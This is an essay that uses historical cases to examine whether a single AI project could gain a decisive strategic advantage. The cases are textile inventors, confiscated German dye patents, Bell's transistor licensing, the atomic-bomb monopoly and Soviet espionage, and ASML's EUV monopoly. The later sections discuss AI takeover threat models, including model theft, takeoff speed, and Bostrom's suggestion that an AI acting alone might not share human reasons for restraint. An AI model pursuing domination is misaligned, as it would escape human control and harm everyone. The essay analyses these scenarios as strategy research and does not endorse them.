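*A Farewell to Alms* (Clark 2006) compares what the most famous textile inventors earned. John Kay, who invented the flying shuttle for weaving, ruined himself trying to enforce his patent. Samuel Crompton, who did not patent his spinning mule, received £500 from manufacturers and £5,000 from Parliament. Edmund Cartwright's patent on the power loom was worthless, and Parliament eventually gave him £10,000. Roberts's patents barely covered his costs. Only Arkwright became rich, with about £500,000 at his death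 in 1792. He earned it largely by running mills, and made most of it after 1781, when other manufacturers were already refusing to honour his patents.

These sums total about £516,000. Clark estimates that by the 1860s, textile innovations were adding £169 million a year to Britain's income, so the inventors received, in total, little more than one day's worth of that gain.

Company accounts also suggest that textile innovators kept little of the gain from their improvements, so the evidence isn't limited to a handful of famous names. Samuel Greg's firm made average profits of 12% between 1796 and 1819 in cotton spinning, the part of the industry that was changing fastest. Richard Hornby's firm made 11% between 1777 and 1809 in weaving, which had not yet mechanised. If Greg had been able to keep his improvements to himself, he should have earned much more than Hornby. Clark also notes that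 textiles produced 11% of national output but accounted for only 17 of the 379 people who died in the 1860s leaving more than £500,000. That comparison is weaker evidence, since most of these people made or inherited their money long after the great inventions.

Most of the gain from the machines went to customers. The cost of turning a pound of raw cotton into yarn fell from nine shillings in 1784 to less than half a shilling in 1832, according to Clark's *The British Industrial Revolution, 1760-1860* (2004). By 1860 British manufacturers were exporting 65% of their cotton goods, so foreigners gained a great deal from machines that Britain had banned from export.

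### The same machines, different results

Other countries had still not caught up with Britain by 1860, even though the designs had leaked, which suggests that designs were not all that mattered. Clark sets industrial output per head in the United Kingdom at 100 and puts Belgium at 44, Switzerland at 41, France at 31 and Germany at 23. Belgium lagged even though it had the Cockerills. Kay moved to France around 1750, and the French crown paid for demonstrations of his flying shuttle, but weavers there were very slow to adopt it.

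Economic historians disagree about what was missing. Robert Allen has argued that labour-saving machines were often not worth buying where labour was cheap. Clark argues that manufacturers could ship machines almost anywhere and obtain the other inputs cheaply, but could not reproduce the social setting in which British workers cooperated. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, propose that most of the world could not read the technical instructions. They searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that in 1870, 84% of all technical books were in English, French, German or Italian, while only 71 books were in Arabic.

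Japan began in much the same position. Its first cotton-spinning mill, which opened in 1867, grew out of an English book that a local lord wanted to read. There was no adequate English-Japanese dictionary, so he spent a year having the book translated into Dutch, which his adviser knew. Japanese also had no words for much of what such books described. Government translators coined them from Chinese roots that educated readers already understood, so "telegraph" became "electric message". They also published dictionaries to standardize the new terms. Of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885, 74% worked for the government. By 1890 Japanese had more technical books than any language except English and French. Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883 and around 60% from the mid-1890s.

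Many other things were changing in Japan, so Juhász and colleagues looked at which industries grew. They compared the wording of each industry's technical manuals with that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Their measure, cosine similarity, treats each text as a list of word frequencies, *a* and *b*, and calculates

(*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. Textile manuals scored high and charcoal manuals low. In Japan, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster in industries that scored one standard deviation higher, and productivity grew 1.2 points faster. This pattern began only after the books appeared. It was weaker in regions where people spoke one of the four main technical languages, and on average it was absent in other regions.

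This is good evidence that Japan's new industries were using British methods, and the timing makes books a plausible reason. But only one country made this change, and its government was also investing in schools and universities. Books did not replace practice, since large Japanese mills set up their own schools to train workers. Clark's explanation is compatible with the one based on books, because a mill needs people who understand its machines and people who will work them well.

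### What lasted

Britain lost its exclusive hold on a design within about five to twenty years, but kept its lead in using such designs for much longer. Around 1850, the area within fifty miles of Manchester still made about 40% of the world's cotton textiles. Gladstone observed that machine-makers settled near the mills rather than the ironworks because they needed to be close to the people who used their machines. Manufacturers there had the first chance to buy each improvement, and enough demand to keep specialist suppliers in business. Spinning machines also kept improving, so an emigrant who memorised one in 1789 knew only that year's version. *After the great inventions* (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022) traces these changes between 1780 and 1835 using 1,465 newspaper advertisements for machinery.

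A thief who copied an AI model would also get its skill, but would still need compute to run it, much as Britain's imitators needed suppliers and large mills.

The skills also spread eventually. Japan had no modern cotton mills before 1867. By 1910, according to Clark's figures, cited by Juhász and colleagues, its spinning mills produced 96% as much per unit of capital as Britain's, and its weaving mills 98%. Chinese mills reached only 79% in spinning and 66% in weaving, although China could also buy the machines. Mills in low-wage countries tended to put more workers on each machine, which raised output per unit of capital, so Japan was further behind in output per worker. Japan still took about forty years to come that close to Britain in output per unit of capital, roughly twice as long as the Americans took to get their first working water frame.

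## German dyes and the Bell System: what happened when patents were opened

Parliament's export ban was meant to keep foreigners from learning how British machines worked. A patent owner, by contrast, publishes the invention, and in return nobody else may use it without permission for a fixed term, which was 17 years in the United States for most of the twentieth century. If a government suddenly opens a leading company's patents to everyone, economists can estimate how much those patents had held back other inventors by checking whether they then produce more. The US government did this to German chemical companies after the First World War and to the Bell telephone monopoly in 1956.

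### How Germany came to dominate dyes

By 1914 German companies made more than 80% of the world's synthetic dyes and had about 90% of the world trade in them. Few would have predicted this in the 1860s, when Britain had more capital, better supplies of raw materials and more experience of industrial chemistry. BASF, Hoechst and Bayer led the industry, so a group of German companies dominated it rather than a single actor.

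These companies had made research a regular part of the business. According to a 1916 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, Hoechst had 350 research chemists and BASF had about as many. Germany's technical schools trained many of the industry's chemists. In ICIS's *Germany beat the British to dominate dyes* (2008), the management scholar Murmann says that German dye firms were much better than British and American ones at shaping the institutions around them, and that Bayer's layers of managers ran production more efficiently than smaller firms could.

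American manufacturers had fallen far behind. German firms received 70% of the US patents for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910, and in 1914 the United States imported 90% of its indigo from Germany.

### What American inventors did with the German patents

In October 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let American firms use enemy-owned patents if this helped the war effort. A week before the Armistice in November 1918, Congress amended the Act to confiscate all enemy-owned patents. The Chemical Foundation then licensed them to American firms at below-market rates, mostly between 1919 and 1922. The licences were non-exclusive, so several firms could use the same patent.

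Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, measured the effect on American invention. They collected 128,953 US patents from 1875 to 1939, covering the 19 classes of chemistry that contained at least one licensed patent. The Patent Office divides these classes into 7,248 narrow subclasses, and American firms had licensed German patents in 336 of them. The economists estimated an equation of the form

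patents by Americans = subclass constant + year constant + *β* × (licensed subclass, after 1918) + *γ* × patents by foreigners

for each subclass and year. The subclass constant absorbs lasting differences between subclasses. The year constant absorbs anything that affected all of them equally, such as better training for chemists. What remains, *β*, is the number of extra patents that Americans obtained each year in a licensed subclass.

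The main estimate of *β* was 0.15, an increase of about 24% on the average of 0.62 American patents per subclass per year after the war. Other versions of the calculation gave increases of 8% to 40%, and Moser and Voena summarise the effect as about 20%. The 8% estimate, which counted each patent only in its primary subclass, was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although more licences in a subclass still predicted more American patents.

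American firms chose to license patents in fields where Americans were weak, which suggests they weren't simply picking fields that were about to grow anyway. Before the Act, Americans had about 50% of the patents in the subclasses where firms later took licences, compared with 85% in all the subclasses with confiscated patents. The result also held when the economists used the number of patents available for licensing, which American firms had not chosen. French inventors, who could not use the licences, did not patent more in the licensed subclasses.

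The effect of the war is harder to separate from the effect of the licences. The British blockade cut off German dyes in 1915, and the price of indigo rose from 20 cents a pound in 1914 to nearly 70 cents in 1917. This gave American firms a strong reason to enter the industry with or without German patents. The economists therefore looked only at patents that mentioned indigo, because the same shortage should have affected all of them. Americans still patented more where they had licences. The sample had only 843 patents, but the result makes it unlikely that the shortage explains the whole increase.

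The estimate may be too low. Moser and Voena traced 727 licensed patents, but *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention*, a Cato Institute research brief on the German side of the same episode, counts 1,246. If some of the additional patents belonged to subclasses that Moser and Voena treated as unlicensed, their comparison would understate the effect.

German inventors soon returned to the American market. The table shows how many US patents they received and their share of the total.

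| Year | German patents, all 19 classes | Share | German patents, licensed subclasses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | 259 | 15% | 103 | 67% |
| 1919 | 32 | 1% | 2 | 2% |
| 1925 | 199 | 8% | 58 | 32% |
| 1930 | 353 | 13% | 103 | 37% |

In the licensed subclasses, Germans received exactly as many patents in 1930 as in 1911, but their share had fallen by almost half. These figures imply that patents by non-Germans in these subclasses rose from about 50 to about 175 a year. Across all 19 classes, patents by non-Germans rose by only about 60%. The Germans lost their dominance of the licensed subclasses because others began to invent more.

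### Why copying took years

American patenting took several years to rise after firms received their licences. The effect first became statistically clear in 1927 and reached full strength in 1931. Since the Patent Office took about three years to grant a patent, the main rise in applications began around 1928, six to nine years after most of the licences. The confiscated patents would have expired by the mid-1930s anyway, yet patenting remained higher in the licensed subclasses until the data end in 1939. This suggests that the licences mattered mostly because they let American firms start learning earlier.

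American firms had a lot to learn before they could use the German patents. The chemical company Du Pont had a licence and an agreement with a British firm that had bought a confiscated Hoechst plant, but Du Pont's first batches of indigo came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's American machinery and patents but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody else knew how to run the machines. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug using the confiscated patents and failed.

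Unlike Samuel Slater, who had brought the skill to America without the drawings, these firms lacked skilled people even though they had the drawings and, in Winthrop's case, the machines.

Some German companies had also left essential details out of their patents. BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures carefully but avoided specifying the catalysts. American firms took nearly ten years to reproduce the process. When a government licenses a patent to other firms, they don't get the details its owner left out. If an AI project relied on secrecy, the government would have even less to license.

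Some of the delay came from staff cuts rather than the difficulty of copying. In 1920, during a recession, Du Pont reduced its dye research staff from 565 to 217. Still, practice seems to have helped. Du Pont's patenting in a subclass rose about four times as much after each licence of its own as after each licence held by another firm. But Du Pont may have taken licences in fields where it already planned to do research, which could explain part of the difference.

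### Bell Labs and the transistor

The Bell System, unlike the German dye industry, was a single actor. Its parent company, AT&T, owned or controlled 98% of US long-distance telephone facilities. Its subsidiary Western Electric made more than 90% of US telecommunications equipment, and Bell Labs did the research. In 1950 Bell Labs had 6,000 employees, about a third of them scientists and engineers. Its researchers invented the transistor, the solar cell and the laser, and founded information theory.

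Even so, Bell was a small part of American invention. It filed about 543 patents a year between 1940 and 1970, or 1% of the US total, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). It also employed about 1% of the country's scientists and engineers. In January 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, alleging that Bell shut competitors out of the equipment market by refusing to license patents and buying only from its own subsidiary.

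Bell had announced the transistor six months earlier. A transistor switches and amplifies electric current, as vacuum tubes did, but is much smaller and more reliable, and it made many new products possible. In 1952 Bell offered every company a standard licence for a $25,000 advance on royalties. That April it held a nine-day symposium where more than 100 people from about 40 companies learned to make transistors. More than 30 companies then bought licences. Sony, then a struggling young company, took one in 1953, and by 1957 it had released a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units.

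Historians usually attribute this generosity to the lawsuit, since high prices would have drawn attention to Bell's market power. Bell's engineers also hoped to benefit from other companies' improvements, which is close to Hanson's argument that a group that exchanges ideas gets ahead of one that works alone. It is hard to know how much this hope would have mattered without the threat of a break-up.

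*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) compared Bell's transistor patents with similar patents from other owners. After licensing began, far more new patents cited Bell's, especially patents in other fields. Follow-on work grew most, proportionally, at companies that had attended the symposia, but companies that had not attended accounted for most of the total increase. Both the teaching at the symposia and the permission to use the patents therefore seem to have mattered. Later royalty cuts had no visible effect.

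The earlier Bell study estimates that citations to the transistor patents rose by 52%, but cautions against taking this figure at face value because it is hard to find an ordinary patent that shows what would have happened to the transistor without licensing. Nagler and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also comparing how different fields built on the same patent, and reach the same conclusion.

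### The 1956 decree

The Defense Department relied on Bell's research and lobbied against breaking up the company. In January 1956 Bell and the government settled with a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement. Bell kept Western Electric but had to limit its business to telecommunications. It also had to license its existing patents free of charge to any applicant except three large companies that already exchanged licences with it. This opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. For later patents, Bell could charge reasonable royalties.

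Watzinger and colleagues estimated the effect by matching 4,533 of the Bell patents published before 1949 with 70,180 patents from other owners. The matched patents had the same year, technology class and number of citations up to 1949. Inventors have to cite the earlier patents they build on, even those that are free to use, so citations from other companies roughly measure how much those companies built on Bell's work.

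The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954. Between 1955 and 1960, other companies cited each Bell patent about 0.135 times a year, 17% more than the 0.115 times expected without the decree, based on the matched patents. If the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents, it amounts to about 940 extra citations over six years. The rise began a year before the decree, possibly because Bell had already proposed to license its patents in 1954.

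General Electric, Westinghouse, RCA and ITT, which together made 12% of all citations to Bell patents, already had access to those patents before the decree and did not cite them more after it. If Bell's fields had simply become more promising, these companies should have cited Bell more too. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70% of the increase in citations, although they had made only a third of the citations. They had few patents to offer Bell in exchange for its own, so they may have found it harder to get a licence before 1956.

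The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, another draft of the same study, puts the rise in citations at 7%. The 2017 draft also reports that total patenting rose by about 25% in the subclasses that contained Bell patents. This estimate assumes that without the decree these subclasses would have gained the same number of applications as the others, although they started with about 9.7 applications a year and the others with about 2.2. If both groups would instead have grown by the same percentage, the extra growth is only about 6%. The extra growth also began in 1953, after Bell had started to license the transistor but before it proposed the decree.

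### Patents were no use without customers

In the final article, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) report a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. The lawsuit concerned the telecommunications industry, which accounted for about 42% of the opened patents.

The likely reason is that Bell still controlled the customers. Its operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones from any other maker. A rival could now legally build a telephone to Bell's design but had almost nobody to sell it to. In other industries, Bell had supplied technology but not sold products, and the decree barred it from doing so, which left newcomers free to use its patents and find their own buyers. The government sued again in 1974, and that suit led to the breakup of the Bell System.

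Patents and control of customers thus each kept rivals out, and opening the patents removed only the first obstacle. A dominant AI company might likewise publish its methods and still be hard to compete with if it controlled the compute or customers that rivals needed.

### How far the leaders held others back

Both episodes suggest that exclusion had worked to some extent, though far from completely, because other inventors produced more once they could use the leader's patents. On the 17% estimate, other companies had been doing about 85% as much work on Bell's inventions as they would have done with free access. But Bell had already licensed many of its patents, at royalties of 1 to 6% of sales, so we can infer little from this about a company that licensed nothing. American dye-makers before the war were closer to facing such a company, and the German patents probably held them back more.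 The 20% estimate compares the extra patents with those of the average subclass, but Americans had been unusually weak in the subclasses where they took licences, so the proportional increase there was probably larger.

Neither leader came close to producing most of the world's inventions. German inventors received two-thirds of the US patents in the licensed subclasses in 1911, but 15% across the 19 chemical classes. Organic chemistry was also just one field among many. US patents understate German output, since German inventors had little reason to patent every invention abroad. Bell's 1% of American patents is roughly comparable to Amazon's share of world R&D spending today.

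Patent counts, like counts of Wikipedia articles, don't measure how much each invention was worth. Weighting patents by citations corrects for this a little. Bell's patents from 1939 to 1956 received an average of 5.2 citations each, compared with 3.3 for other patents in the same technology classes. Bell had about 2.6% of the patents in those classes, so it received about 4% of the citations.

Citations still don't measure the transistor's value, and a company that kept such an invention to itself might have gained much more than the 4% figure suggests. Bell never tried to do this, and began licensing the transistor widely within five years of inventing it, while the government was suing to break the company up.

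## The American monopoly on the atomic bomb

Bell shared the transistor while it was fighting a lawsuit. The US government, by contrast, funded the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and did not want to share the technology. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and was the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested one 49 months later, in August 1949.

The project also came unusually close to producing most of the world's progress in its field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom cites it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an example of a single project that had more relevant capability than the rest of the world combined, because so many of the best physicists had moved to its laboratory at Los Alamos.

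### Why the Soviet Union took four years

The Soviet government learned early on about Western work on the atomic bomb. Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* reports that an informant in the civil service told the Soviets within days of Britain's secret 1941 decision to begin bomb research. The physicist Georgy Flyorov found out without spies, by noticing that American, British and German scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear physics. He concluded that they must be working in secret and wrote to Stalin in 1942.

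Stalin started a small project but gave it few resources during the war. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about the historian David Holloway's book on the Soviet programme, reports that the secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, suspected the spies' reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. The bombing of Hiroshima ended that suspicion. Stalin then told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, to ask for whatever he liked.

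The Soviets therefore lagged largely because they started late. In *Klaus Fuchs*, published in the London Review of Books, the molecular biologist Max Perutz pointed out that they needed no more time than the Western physicists, who started in early 1941 and finished in July 1945. But the Soviets had a great deal of help that the Western physicists did not.

Much of the Soviet intelligence on the bomb came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who went to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944. Fuchs described implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the nuclear material until it detonates, and supplied a sketch of the bomb with its main dimensions. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that Oscar Seborer also passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946. Kurchatov couldn't tell his colleagues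 where his information came from, so he presented it as his own suggestions, which they then researched and checked.

In August 1945, days after the bombings, the US government also released the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The report left out implosion but described the methods that had worked for producing plutonium and enriched uranium, so other countries could avoid some dead ends.

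Without any stolen information, Soviet physicists would probably have finished their first bomb in 1951 or 1952, according to estimates in Carnegie Quarterly. On those estimates, espionage saved the Soviets roughly 1.5 to 3 years, and without it they would have been 5.5 to 7.5 years behind the United States. Holloway stresses that they could use the stolen information only because their own nuclear physics was already advanced. They later developed a hydrogen bomb independently.

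The Soviet Union also needed uranium, which espionage could not supply. It had little of its own, and the United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's supply. In 1945 Soviet search teams found a large stock in occupied Germany, which by the Soviets' own account saved them at least a year. This saving can't simply be added to the time that espionage saved, since work on the design and the materials went on in parallel. Mines in East Germany and Tajikistan supplied more uranium. The first Soviet reactor started up in late 1946 and the first production reactor in mid-1948. Chemists separated the first plutonium metal in mid-1949, shortly before the test. By then plutonium was holding up the project, so more secrets about the bomb's design would hardly have helped. Carnegie Quarterly cites a 1950 estimate by the US Central Intelligence Agency that the Soviet project employed up to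 460,000 people, compared with about 130,000 on the Manhattan Project at its peak.

Britain had an even better source of knowledge than the Soviet Union, since its physicists had worked at Los Alamos and Fuchs, who had spied for the Soviets, returned to Britain to work on nuclear research. But Britain didn't test a bomb until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union.

Stealing a trained AI model would be more like stealing a finished bomb than Fuchs's sketch. The 2025 paper *Against racing to AGI* argues that a developer is unlikely to gain a huge lead if well-resourced thieves can steal its models and are good at using and improving them.

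### What wartime secrecy did to other inventions

The Manhattan Project leaked, but the US government also ran a much broader secrecy programme that was more successful. From July 1940, the Patent Office could order applicants to keep their inventions secret and could withhold their patents. Applicants who disobeyed risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, covering about one application in 25, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945.

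*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used the orders to measure the effects of secrecy, but it leaves out the Manhattan Project's patents, most of which stayed secret after 1945.

Gross tested whether the secret inventions leaked by listing 1,143 words that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war. Nearly 100 of them came from secret patents. Until 1945, books and other patents used those words no more than the other new words, although the secret inventions were on average more important. Their use then jumped. This suggests that the secrecy orders kept the inventions out of public view, though other wartime restrictions ended at about the same time and may explain part of the jump. A search of published texts also can't detect spies such as Fuchs.

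Secrecy also held back American inventors. The Patent Office had chosen the more important inventions, so Gross could not simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones. Applications from 1940 stayed secret for years, however, while those from 1945 stayed secret for only a few months. Gross therefore calculated

effect of shorter secrecy = (secret − ordinary patents, filed in 1945) − (secret − ordinary patents, filed in 1940)

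where each term is the share of patents that later patents cited, within the same technology class. As long as the Patent Office applied the same standard throughout the war, its preference for important inventions cancels out. Gross found no sign that the standard had changed.

Among inventors without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940. The difference came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years after the original, and it faded later. Inventors had missed several years of building on the older inventions but had not permanently forgotten them. There was no detectable effect on whether a patent became highly cited, so inventors may have built on the most influential inventions anyway.

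Secrecy affected the inventing firms too. Those with a larger share of secret patents in a field were more likely to stop patenting there, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was concentrated among small firms and firms without government research contracts. Some firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because large firms should then have reacted more strongly than small ones.

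Inventions by the government's research contractors did not lose citations, possibly because contractors could ask permission to share secret work, especially with military suppliers. This limits Hanson's argument that a secretive group gives up what it could have learned from others. A small company working alone would give up a lot, but a state could let thousands of its own researchers exchange ideas while keeping foreigners out.

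### Bostrom's table of technology races

Bostrom discusses the bomb in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, where he considers whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. By this he means a technological or other advantage large enough for complete world domination. He compares when countries acquired six technologies that the superpowers considered strategically important.

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate lag | Third |
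|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | Britain, 1968 (bought from the United States) |
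| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | Britain, 1979 |

The median lag is 20 months, but the exact figures depend on what counts as the same technology. In August 1953, nine months after the American test, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got some of its power from fusion. Bostrom gives a lag of 36 months because he counts to 1955, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got most of its power from fusion.

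Another reason the lags are short is that the table compares two superpowers that were both spending heavily to keep up. The third country was between 5 and 42 years behind the first. A leading AI project with one determined and well-funded rival might be months ahead of that rival and many years ahead of everyone else.

Bostrom also mentions public-key cryptography, which needed no factories to develop. It lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas by the early 1970s. They kept them secret, but academics discovered the same ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1978.

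Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical, so the outcome depends on how fast AI takes off. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it together. In between, it could go either way, and even two projects that overlap may end up far apart. Bostrom gives an example:

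1. A project takes nine months to go from human-level AI to the "crossover", the point where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does.
2. It takes another three months to reach strong superintelligence.
3. A second project starts six months after the first.
4. The leader finishes in month 12, but the follower doesn't reach the crossover until month 15.

Both projects improve at the same time for six months, yet the leader has superintelligence three months before its rival's AI can do most of the work of improving itself. The example assumes the follower learns nothing from the leader during the takeoff. Bostrom thinks copying could become harder as the gap widens, because the leader may have moved to technology the follower can't yet use. He also expects an AI to leak less than a human organisation, since it would have no unhappy employees to bribe, but he admits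 software could be especially easy to steal. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that a lead could be decisive even in a slower takeoff.

Katja Grace's (2014) reading guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 7*, includes a reply in which Christiano disagreed with Bostrom's emphasis. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group earns more by selling them widely, and that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world. A team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, a jump he considered conceivable but unlikely. By the same reckoning, a project that spends $100 billion would need to become only 100 times as productive. One commenter objected that a project might need to match only the world's armies rather than its whole economy. Christiano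 replied that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the $1 billion team smaller than the world's militaries.

### Why the monopoly did not become dominance

Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one, between 1945 and 1949 and for some time afterwards. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy any other country's nuclear industry. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated a first strike or the threat of one. In 1946 the government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology, and the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because the other members could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union.

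For most of the monopoly, the United States had very few bombs. The US Department of Energy (DOE, 1993) puts the stockpile at 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In early 1947 the stockpile probably consisted of unassembled parts for about seven bombs. The United States had no long-range missiles, and the few dozen bombers that could carry the weapon would have had to fly from overseas bases through Soviet air defences.

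In the discussion of Grace's post, one commenter suggested that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities and quickly built more bombs while the Soviet Union was in disarray. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The size of the American stockpile supports the second view, at least for 1946 and 1947.

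Stalin also knew from Fuchs how few bombs the United States had. Soviet negotiators took a hard line on Berlin and Eastern Europe to show that the bomb did not frighten them, and in mid-1948 the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. American officials discussed using the bomb as a bargaining tool, but according to Carnegie Quarterly they never devised a clear strategy for winning concessions with it.

The small stockpile was partly a choice. The United States built only 4 bombs in 1947 but 123 in 1949. Better designs account for some of the increase, including one that got 75% more explosive power from the same amount of nuclear material. But a government determined to dominate the world would probably still have built more bombs sooner. The American lead in numbers grew after the monopoly ended, and by 1952 the United States had 841 bombs, far more than the Soviet Union. Lack of capability is a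 good explanation for American restraint in 1946 but a weaker one for 1950, when the United States had 299 bombs and the Soviet Union had only recently tested its first.

Bostrom argues that an AI acting on its own might not share human reasons for restraint, such as moral limits and fear of losing what one has. People in charge of an AI project could still have those reasons. They would also face other countries with nuclear weapons, which the United States did not in 1945. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on racing to build superintelligence, argues that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage only if the technology suddenly shifted the balance of power and could undermine other countries' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* adds that slow progress in robotics could delay the manufacture of new weapons, much as the supply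 of plutonium delayed the Soviet bomb. Unless software alone could disarm its rivals, a project with a one-year lead would have to design, build and deploy the necessary weapons within that year.

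## ASML and the machines that print advanced chips

ASML, a Dutch company, has been the only maker of commercial extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which chipmakers use to print the finest layers of the most advanced chips, including those that train and run AI models. The first products containing chips made with these machines went on sale in 2019, and by late 2026 no rival had shown a working chip made with its own EUV machine. ASML's monopoly has lasted longer than the four years in which the United States was the only nuclear power.

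### How the machines print a chip

In lithography, chipmakers use light to print circuits onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. Hacker, in *How ASML took over the world*, describes the process roughly as follows:

1. The chipmaker coats the wafer with a chemical that reacts to light.
2. A machine projects light onto the wafer in the pattern of the circuit, which softens the coating wherever the light lands.
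3. The chipmaker washes away the softened coating and etches grooves into the silicon underneath.
4. Metal later fills the grooves, and the cycle repeats for the next layer.

Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer details. The standard formula is

smallest feature = *k* × wavelength / numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and *k* depends on the rest of the process. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), while EUV machines use 13.5. According to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, the standard EUV machine has an aperture of 0.33 and prints features of 13 nanometres, and the newest has an aperture of 0.55 and prints features of 8. Both figures imply a *k* of about 0.32. To go below the limit of a DUV machine, chipmakers have to expose the same layer several times, which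 costs more and spoils more chips.

The machine makes EUV light from molten tin, because neither lamps nor lasers can produce it directly. It drops the tin into a vacuum chamber, where one laser pulse flattens each droplet and a second turns it into a plasma, about 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun, that emits the light. The latest commercial machines do this 60,000 times a second, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*.

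Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. The mirrors have more than 100 layers. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, wrote in the *Innovation Report* (2023) of ERT, a European business group, that if a mirror were scaled up to the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be less than a millimetre high. The table that holds the wafer has to be accurate to a quarter of a nanometre, and ASML says the machine checks and adjusts the table's position 20,000 times a second.

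### Three decades of development

The Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita presented the first EUV images in 1986, to a sceptical audience. ASML started its EUV programme in 1997, according to *Making EUV*, the company's own history of the technology (Hofman 2022). Jos Benschop, who led the programme, once predicted volume production by 2006. ASML shipped its first prototypes that year, to research centres in Belgium and New York State, but the first commercial product made with EUV, a Samsung phone, did not appear until 2019. ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. Hacker reports that, by some estimates, the whole industry had spent over $20 billion by 2014.

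Much of the delay came after the basic machine worked. The light source in the 2010 machine produced one watt. To print 125 wafers an hour, ASML needed 250 watts, a level it reached in 2018. Engineers from ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC worked together on a machine until it could process 500 wafers a day for a month. They halved the size of the tin droplets without losing any light, so less debris landed on the mirror that collects the light and the mirror needed replacing less often.

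### Many inventors, one seller

ASML had help inventing most of what goes into the machine. Three US national laboratories did much of the early work. Livermore developed mirrors, Sandia the light source and Berkeley the testing equipment. When budget cuts threatened the research, Intel led a group of companies that took it over in 1997 and invested more than $270 million. The group later admitted ASML but never its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon. The only other established equipment maker in the group was Silicon Valley Group, an American company that ASML bought in 2001.

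The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and another German company, Trumpf, makes the lasers. Cymer, in San Diego, developed the light source, and ASML bought it for $2.5 billion. To help pay for this, ASML sold a 23% stake in 2012 to its three largest customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, which also contributed to its research costs.

ASML now has about 5,100 suppliers, which account for about 80% of its materials. Many of them spend years developing parts that have almost no use outside its machines, according to Silicon Canals, a technology news site. ASML assembles the machine, writes much of its control software and makes the parts work together, which is difficult research in its own right because a change to one part can force changes in several others. But ASML is better described as a company that combines other companies' innovations in its own product than as a single actor that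 produced them all. Its own R&D spending was €2.0 billion in 2019, less than 0.1% of what the world now spends.

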